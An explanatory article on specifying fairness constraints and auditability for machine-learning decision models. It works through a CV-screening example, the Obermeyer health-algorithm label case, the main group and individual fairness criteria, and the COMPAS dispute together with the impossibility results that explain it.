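# Fairness constraints and auditability as design requirements for AI models

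## The design task and a worked example

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to predict an outcome in new ones. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, lenders to price loans, and welfare agencies to pick out claims for checking. A model can treat groups of people very differently without anyone intending it, including groups that differ in a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which the law or the designer forbids unjustified differences. A fairness constraint is a limit on a measured difference between groups that the trained model must respect. A system is auditable if its features, records and access arrangements allow someone to check claims about it, including the claim that the model stays within its fairness constraint.

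When fairness and auditability are design requirements, the team defines them before training starts rather than examining them only once the model exists. Each requirement must be specific enough to show whether the finished model fails it. It consists of a measurable statement, a tolerance (the largest acceptable difference between groups), a test that produces the measurement, and a named person who answers for the result.

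No model could fail some of the sentences that pass for fairness requirements. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give the example of a loan system that must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A tester cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, to false positives or to something else, and "financial background" might cover income, employment history or place of residence. The sentence also ignores lending law. A version that someone could check would settle at least four points:

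- whom the requirement protects;
- which characteristics the decision must not turn on;
- which attributes the system may use even though they produce a difference, because the context justifies them (a licensing office may refuse a driving test to blind applicants);
- which notion of fairness applies.

Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, define a fairness requirement as an explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statement, but report that most companies rely on checklists and team discussions instead. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) describes knowledge about fairness as scattered across law, ethics and engineering, and reports that practitioners often disagree on which notion of fairness applies. Ramadan and colleagues attribute much discrimination by software to missing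 requirements. They may well be right, but they argue from cases and do not compare projects with and without such requirements.

### One model, two groups

Suppose a company receives 2,000 CVs, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a model decides which ones a recruiter will read. Group A has 400 qualified applicants and group B has 200. The model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

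The model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which in this example is whether the applicant is qualified. The example assumes that the labels are correct, though most hiring data is less reliable than that. For each CV, the model computes a score that rises with the estimated chance that the applicant is qualified. The company sets a threshold, and the model selects everyone whose score reaches it. With a lower threshold, the model selects more qualified applicants, but also more unqualified ones.

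A confusion table counts the four combinations of decision and label.

| Group A | Qualified | Unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 320 | 60 | 380 |
| Not selected | 80 | 540 | 620 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Qualified | Unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not selected | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come straight out of these counts.

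| Quantity | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that is qualified | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model selects | 380/1,000 = 38% | 240/1,000 = 24% |
| True positive rate | Among the qualified, the share the model selects | 320/400 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Among the unqualified, the share the model selects | 60/600 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
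| Positive predictive value | Among those selected, the share who are qualified | 320/380 = 84% | 160/240 = 67% |

The selection-rate ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, here 24/38, or 0.63. It is often called the impact ratio in bias audits, which check a system's results for differences between groups.

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, and yet the selection rates are 14 points apart. The reason is that a selection rate mixes the two kinds of applicant in proportion to their numbers:

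selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The selection rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for B. The predictive values also differ, because B has proportionally fewer qualified applicants and more unqualified ones who can be selected by mistake. One in three of the selected CVs a recruiter reads from B therefore comes from an unqualified applicant, compared with about one in six from A.

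Whether this model is fair depends on the measure. A qualified applicant has the same chance of selection in either group, but an applicant drawn at random from B has a much lower chance than one drawn from A. A team that picks its measure after building the tables can therefore report either success or failure. Choosing the measure in advance prevents this. The two requirements for the CV model might look like this, with a tolerance chosen only for illustration.

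| | Fairness | Auditability |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Qualified applicants from A and B have the same chance of selection | Someone outside the team can rebuild both confusion tables for any past month |
| Tolerance | True positive rates differ by at most 5 percentage points | Rebuilt and reported counts agree exactly |
| Test | Compute both rates on CVs that the team kept out of training | An auditor picks a month at random and recounts from stored scores, thresholds, labels and group records |
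| Person responsible | The head of recruitment, by name, before release | The head of engineering, by name, every quarter |

The example model passes the fairness test with a difference of zero. The same model would have failed if the company had required a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. The auditability requirement also has to come early, because nobody can recover a score that the system never stored or a threshold that someone changed without a note.

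### Why deleting the protected attribute does not settle the matter

Removing the group column from the model's inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", would not necessarily change anything in the example, because a model that never received the column could produce exactly these tables. The gap in selection rates follows from the base rates.

Removal also leaves in place any proxies, which are other features that can stand in for the missing one. Suppose 300 of the CVs from A mention a certain sports club and only 50 of those from B do. Guessing that a CV mentioning the club comes from A would be right 300 times in 350, or 86% of the time. If the model learns to score CVs higher for mentioning the club, most of the CVs that benefit will be from A. An Amazon tool for reviewing job applications marked down CVs containing the word "women". Ramadan and colleagues cite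 another Amazon case, from 2016, in which delivery software excluded some Black neighbourhoods in the United States from a free-delivery service, although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity.

Some proxies come from facts about society, as with the sports club. Others arise inside the system, when one component passes information derived from a protected attribute to another. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which a first model checks identity and money-laundering risk. It uses nationality and place of birth, as money-laundering rules permit, to produce a risk score. A second model uses that score as an input when setting credit lines. An engineer who inspected only the second model's inputs would not find nationality among them.

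Equal selection rates do not rule out proxies either. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel. He checks for this by breaking each decision down into each feature's contribution, and then training a second model to predict the protected attribute from those contributions. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first one is treating the groups differently.

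A team could also try to delete the proxies, but this soon removes useful information. Years of experience, for example, may differ between the groups and still be relevant to the job, so the team has to decide whether using each such feature is justified. The people who test the model need the protected attribute even if the model never uses it, because they can't fill in the two confusion tables without knowing who belongs to which group. Whether they may lawfully collect it is a separate question.

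### From employment tests to machine learning

Both requirements are decades older than the debate about fairness in machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by bodies that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether hiring and university admission tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, called a test biased if a single prediction line fitted to everyone was consistently too high or too low for one group. Thorndike wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be equal across groups. In the CV example this is 380/400 = 0.95 for A and 240/200 = 1.2 for B, so by his measure the model favours B, the group with the lower selection rate. In 1973 Cole proposed equal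 true positive rates, which the CV model has, and Linn set out equal positive predictive values, which it lacks, though he did not recommend them as a standard.

This work largely stopped after 1976. Its contributors had come to see that each formula involved a value judgement that they could not make using statistics. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because the work had produced no generally agreed method of telling a fair test from an unfair one.

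Regulators needed a measure that their staff could compute. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no trace of the rule before California's 1972 guidance and no official reason for the figure. According to one account from the drafting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and it spared officials a statistical test they couldn't run. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which were still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in June 2026.

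For the CV model, the four-fifths threshold is 30.4%, based on group A's selection rate of 38%. Group B's rate is 24%. If A's rate stayed the same, the model would have to select 304 applicants from B to meet the threshold, 64 more than it does now.

The Uniform Guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With ten applicants in each group, four selections against three give a ratio of 0.75, and one more selection from the second group brings it to 1. The Guidelines also contain an early duty of auditability, under which employers should keep records of how their procedures affect each group and make them available for inspection. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies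 may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

The agencies called the four-fifths figure a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. It served as a filter when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment provisions of the Act, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year, as Watkins and Chen report. That role may be ending. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, the federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its regulations, and a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

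Research on fairness in machine learning grew quickly from 2016, partly because of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Much of this research rediscovered the criteria of the 1970s, and it also borrowed the four-fifths ratio. Watkins and Chen show how researchers turned the ratio into a "disparate impact" metric without the original rule's qualifications, and how software toolkits then spread the metric. Ferrara similarly describes the usual practice as computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

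### The order of the work

A team starts by deciding what to predict and what to equalise between groups, because every later measurement depends on those two choices. It then works out whether its chosen fairness criteria can all be met at once, given the groups' base rates, and what the law requires and forbids, including remedies for unfairness. Next, it trains the model under the fairness constraint, or changes the data, the thresholds or the choice of model, and tests the result on people whose records were not used in training. The audit comes last, but the team needs to keep records for it from the first decision about the label.

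## Choosing what to predict and what to equalise between groups

Most fairness criteria compare a model's decisions with the label, so they assume the label is correct. If the label is wrong more often for one group, a model can meet such a criterion and still treat that group badly. A team therefore has to choose the label before it picks a criterion.

### How a label misled a health algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", which provides extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply programs of this type to about 200 million people a year. The program predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year and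 did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the program's inputs, its scores and the outcome data, which outsiders rarely get.

The program looked fair when measured against costs, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score). But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to getting care and to the way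 the health system treats Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' need.

To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction, replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are shares of the selected group, not a Black patient's chance of selection, and the 46.5% comes from the simulation, not a retrained model. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, are right that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they attribute the whole rise to a better label.

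Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
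| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, but the models differ much more in whom they select than in what they capture. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758.

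Criminal justice and hiring have the same problem, with fewer alternative measures to choose from. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk that Black people pose. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less distorted, but there is no record of who actually offended. In hiring, "qualified" might mean that a recruiter once hired the person, a supervisor rated them well or they passed a work test. Recruiters' choices and supervisors' ratings can both reflect prejudice.

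A team can compare candidate labels on a small sample before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased of three health labels using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available.

### Demographic parity

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the model selects them. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of selection among applicants in group A.

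Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The CV model fails, with 38% against 24%.

The best reason to use demographic parity is that its formula does not use the label. If past recruiters undervalued group B, a label taken from their decisions cannot hide the gap in selection rates. The criterion also deals with proxies, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness*, because under exact parity, knowing whether someone was selected does not help predict their group.

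The main objection to demographic parity is that it can rule out a perfect model. If 40% of 1,000 applicants in group A and 20% of 1,000 in group B are qualified, a perfect model would select 400 people from A and 200 from B, which violates parity. To fill the same 600 places equally, the company would have to select 300 from each group, rejecting 100 qualified people in A and accepting 100 unqualified people in B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that a predictor that matches the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. Their argument is persuasive if the base rates are real, but if they come from a biased label, a model that matches the label reproduces its bias.

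Demographic parity also doesn't determine who gets selected within each group. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their poor results to justify rejecting the rest. Hardt and colleagues note that the same thing can happen without malice when there is too little training data on a group to identify its qualified members. A gap between groups may also have a legitimate explanation. Ferrara describes a ranking that correlates with gender only because education correlates with gender, and forcing parity there could make the ranking less useful.

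### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The CV model meets both, since it selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in each group.

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed these two criteria for machine learning, stress that a perfect model always satisfies them. They also argue that the criteria give companies a reason to improve their predictions. A company that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, so qualified members of that group lose out. Under equal opportunity, the company must select the same share of qualified people from each group, and it bears the cost of the extra mistakes until it improves its predictions. Equalized odds strengthens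 this incentive and also protects people who lack the outcome, which matters when selection is a burden, such as an investigation.

The extra protection can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate what a lender would earn under each rule, assuming a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

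| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for White borrowers, but the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to predict. The percentages depend on these data and the assumed profit threshold, so another lender would have to calculate its own.

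Both criteria rely on the label, so any fault in the label affects them too. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of people with disabilities who fail to repay a loan because employers would not hire them. Equal opportunity compares only people who repaid, so it leaves this group out.

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a different objection, which holds even if the label is correct. Suppose a second model gives each of the same 2,000 applicants one of three scores, and each score equals the true share of applicants with that score who are qualified.

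| Score | Applicants in A | Qualified in A | Applicants in B | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 55 | 800 | 80 |

The company selects everyone with a score of at least 0.5. All applicants face the same standard, but the true positive rate is 86% (345/400) in A and 60% (120/200) in B. The rates differ because scores are distributed differently in the two groups, a problem that economists call infra-marginality. To raise B's rate to A's, the company would have to select about 525 more applicants from B, each with a one-in-ten chance of being qualified. To lower A's rate to B's, it would have to reject all 150 applicants from A with a score of 0.5 and about 33 of those with a score of 0.9.

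Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that it is often better to estimate each person's chance of the outcome as accurately as possible, using the protected attribute if that helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions, such as a university that benefits from a diverse student body.

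The objection is strong when the scores cannot be improved. In the table, though, 80 of B's 200 qualified applicants have a score of 0.1, compared with 55 of A's 400. If a work sample or a longer form would show that those 80 people are qualified, the gap in true positive rates is a reason to collect it. Hardt and colleagues had this incentive in mind.

### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

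Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The CV model fails, with 84% against 67%.

The argument for this criterion is based on how the person acting on the model's decisions responds to them. A recruiter who notices that selected applicants from B disappoint more often has a reason to trust their selection less, and a qualified applicant from B then suffers for the model's mistakes about others.

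However, predictive parity can mislead as a test of whether a company applied the same standard to both groups. The second model applies one standard, but its predictive values are 345/450, or 77%, in A and 120/200, or 60%, in B. The predictive value is higher in A because a larger share of its selected applicants are far above the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) follows the legal scholar Ian Ayres in recommending comparing people at the threshold instead. In each group, half of the applicants who score exactly 0.5 are qualified, so the standard is the same.

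Calibration within groups extends this comparison to every score. If S is the score, then for every value z and each group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = z, G = g) = z

The second model meets this condition by construction. The condition cannot be checked for the first model from the confusion tables alone, because they do not contain the scores. But if that model gave all 620 selected applicants the same score, the accurate figure for the pool would be 77%, which is too low for A and too high for B.

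*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why calibration matters. If a score of 0.5 means different things in two groups, anyone who uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The paper also proves that when base rates differ between groups, calibrated scores generally cannot have equal error rates across them.

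Calibration is a weak guarantee on its own. A model that gave every applicant in A a score of 0.4 and every applicant in B a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, because those are the base rates. With a threshold of 0.3, it would select everyone in A and nobody in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of scheme to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that deliberately ignores income and credit history and scores people only by where they live can produce calibrated scores and still turn away reliable borrowers in poorer areas. Calibration also depends on the label, which is why the health program was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

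### Individual fairness

All the criteria so far are averages over groups, and an average can conceal how a model treats particular people. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, means treating similar people similarly. It needs a distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, that expresses how much applicants x and y differ for the purpose of the job. If M(x) is the probability that the model selects x, then for every pair of applicants:

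|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are a distance of 0.05 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A fixed threshold easily breaks this rule, because two almost identical CVs can fall on either side of it, giving one applicant a 100% chance of selection and the other none. To comply, the CV model would have to choose partly at random near the threshold, with the probability of selection rising gradually from 0 to 1.

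This criterion would not allow a firm to pick the wrong members of a group on purpose, since the firm would have to treat equally strong applicants alike. It requires a distance that measures how similar two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues call the availability of this distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they expect it to be public and open to revision.

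*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what "similar" means and mentions a human arbiter as an alternative. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes having a panel of experts judge a small sample of pairs, but concedes that no sample can guarantee that the rule holds for all pairs.

An agreed distance measure can still place the groups far apart. If the panel counts unpaid internships as experience and few people in B could afford one, the similarity rule permits very different treatment of A and B. For this problem, Dwork and colleagues offer a variant that enforces demographic parity between the groups and keeps the similarity rule within each group.

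### Counterfactual fairness

Decisions, labels and group membership do not show why two groups get different results. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending cases to prove this. In one, the score uses a stand-in for race, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. The two cases produce identical statistics, so any test based on those statistics gives the same result for both, and telling them apart requires assumptions about causes.

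Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, build a criterion on such assumptions. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. For an applicant from A with features x:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

The arrow means that the analyst sets the group to that value in a causal model, which specifies what influences what. The calculation has three steps:

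1. Estimate the applicant's unobserved background factors, such as ability, from the CV and the group.
2. Change the group in the causal model.
3. Recalculate every feature that the group influences, and run the predictor on the result.

Suppose that group membership affects which sports club people join but not their ability. An applicant from group A mentions her club on her CV. Had she belonged to group B, she would probably not have joined, but her ability would be the same. If removing the club from her CV lowers her chance of selection, the model is not counterfactually fair to her. We cannot tell from the CV model's confusion tables whether it is counterfactually fair.

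Kusner and colleagues use the criterion to show how removing the protected attribute can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. In a simple linear model, adding race as an input solves the problem because the model can then separate the effect of race on car colour from the effect of aggression.

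The researchers also tested the approach on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex influence both test scores and grades, and estimated a hidden "knowledge" factor that race and sex do not influence. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.929 with the knowledge factor alone. A version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the researchers judged fairness by assuming that their causal model was true.

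The main weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it depends on a causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many causal models fit the same data and that even experiments cannot confirm all the assumptions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the definition tacitly requires imagining a person of another race whose other features stay the same. Strictly, Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only the features that race does not influence. But race may influence nearly everything on a CV, in which case the analyst has to invent most of the counterfactual person's history.

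*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the objection in its title. The standard method for counterfactual fairness builds the score only from factors that group membership does not influence. If those factors have the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores, and one threshold gives equal selection rates. A model that predicts the label perfectly can therefore fail counterfactual fairness as well as demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues accept this because they think decisions should not rest on the label if group membership causes a difference in it.

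### Matching the criterion to the decision

A doubtful label limits the choice of fairness criterion most, because equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare predictions with the label. If the label records past judgements and the team cannot find a better one, demographic parity is the practical choice, or counterfactual fairness if domain experts can defend a causal model. If the label records an event such as repayment, criteria that use it are more informative, though the team should still ask what produced the event.

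If the label is sound, the choice of what to equalise depends on whom each kind of error harms. In hiring, a qualified applicant whom the model rejects loses the chance of a job, while an unqualified applicant whom it selects takes up some of a recruiter's reading time, which favours equal opportunity. In welfare checks, the harm falls on honest claimants selected for investigation, so equal false positive rates come first. Where both errors do serious damage, equalized odds covers both. If the model passes a score to a doctor or judge who makes the decision, that person needs the score to mean the same thing in every group, so calibration is the minimum requirement.

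A lender with enough capital can lower the threshold for one group without refusing anyone in the other, but a care programme with limited places cannot, because each patient it admits takes a place from someone else. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that the purpose of the score in such a programme is to find the patients who would benefit most. It is then natural to compare the last patients admitted from each group. If those from one group are much sicker, the programme has applied a stricter threshold to that group. Obermeyer and colleagues chose a measure related to calibration because it fitted how hospitals used the scores.

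For the company with 2,000 CVs, equal opportunity is a reasonable choice if "qualified" means having passed a work test that everyone took. If the word means that past recruiters would have hired the applicant, equal true positive rates show only that the model copies the recruiters' preferences equally well in both groups, and the 14-point gap in selection rates deserves more attention.

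## Which fairness criteria conflict, and by how much

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, became the best-known case of conflicting fairness criteria in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents ProPublica's evidence. Reporters matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with criminal records. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, they treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending, and they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

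| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a score of 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low score.

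Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same in both groups, since 63% of the people who received one in one group and 59% in the other went on to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the product, and that defendants wrongly marked as future criminals saw it very differently.

Both sides calculated correctly from the same counts but divided by different totals. ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had a higher-risk score, while Northpointe measured what share of the people with a higher-risk score reoffended.

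The difference in false positive rates matters if courts act on the scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered a policy under which a higher-risk score adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Average penalties for non-reoffenders in two groups then differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the score added a year in prison, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders, and the gap among reoffenders would be about the same. Age and criminal record explain part of the difference in false positives. The odds that a non-reoffender had a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

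The data have two known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built their two-year data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The data also use new arrests to measure reoffending. American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year that Chouldechova cites, so many people without a new arrest may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every figure in the table could be misleading.

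### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed, using only counts of people, that Northpointe's finding largely explains ProPublica's. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR, FPR and PPV be its true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value.

1. A group of n people contains n × p who have the outcome, and the model selects n × p × TPR of them.
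2. For each of these correct selections, the model makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 80%, for example, it makes one wrong selection for every four correct ones. The number of false positives is therefore n × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains n × (1 − p) people who lack the outcome. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

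If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first factor, the odds of the outcome, can differ between them. These odds rise with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate (FPR). The ratio between the two groups' FPRs equals the ratio between their odds. The one useful exception is a model that never selects anyone wrongly, which has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses many people who have the outcome.

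In the CV-screening example, the odds of being qualified are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in group B. If the company wants both the predictive value and the true positive rate to be 80% in each group, the false positive rates must be 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% in A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in B. The model then selects 320 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants from A, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants from B. An unqualified applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be selected in A as in B.

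Chouldechova lists three ways out, each of which gives up one of the three equalities. They look like this for the CV model.

| Equality given up | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Predictive value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 30% and 80% | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% |
| False positive rates | 80% and 80% | 13.3% and 5% | 80% and 80% |
| Predictive values | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 84% and 67% |

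In the first row, the model would have to reject 280 of A's 400 qualified applicants. Similarly, Chouldechova calculated that to give Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% now. She thinks the option in the last row may be preferable in at least some cases, since the first two help people with one outcome by treating people with the other worse.

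The formula also shows that the difference in base rates could produce most of the COMPAS gap by itself. If the predictive value were 61% and the true positive rate 65% for both groups, the false positive rate would still be 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A program that satisfied Northpointe's criterion exactly and found reoffenders equally well in both groups would therefore still have a 17-point gap, compared with the 21-point gap that ProPublica objected to.

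### The same conflict in scores

The conflict does not depend on the choice of threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for the scores themselves, with three conditions: the scores are calibrated within groups, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and so do people who lack it. The last two correspond to equal true positive and false positive rates.

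In the proof, p is again a group's base rate, x is the average score of its members who have the outcome (the positives), and y is the average score of those who don't (the negatives). Each group has both positives and negatives.

1. Take the m people in a group who have a score of z. Their scores add up to m × z. Calibration means that a share z of them are positives, so the number of positives is also m × z.
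2. Adding up over all the scores, the total score in the group equals its number of positives. The average score is therefore p.
3. Positives make up a share p of the group and negatives a share 1 − p, so the average score is also px + (1 − p)y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.
4. Now suppose two groups, with base rates p₁ and p₂, have the same x and the same y. Then p₁(1 − x) = (1 − p₁)y and p₂(1 − x) = (1 − p₂)y.
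5. If x = 1, then y = 0. Every positive has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.
6. If x is below 1, dividing both equations gives p₁/(1 − p₁) = y/(1 − x) = p₂/(1 − p₂). The groups have the same odds, so their base rates are equal.

The third step explains why the criteria conflict. An imperfect model gives positives scores below 1, and calibration requires the negatives' scores to add up to the positives' total shortfall. The more positives there are for each negative, the higher the negatives' average score.

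The previous section's model, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, shows the conflict. It is calibrated in both groups, but qualified applicants' scores average 0.715 in group A and 0.43 in group B, and unqualified applicants' scores average 0.19 and 0.14. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a recruiter's estimates and to models that use the protected attribute.

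Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates in the CV example differ by 0.2, so qualified applicants would need an average score of at least 0.895. With an error of 5%, f rises to 0.32, which is more than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts the example.

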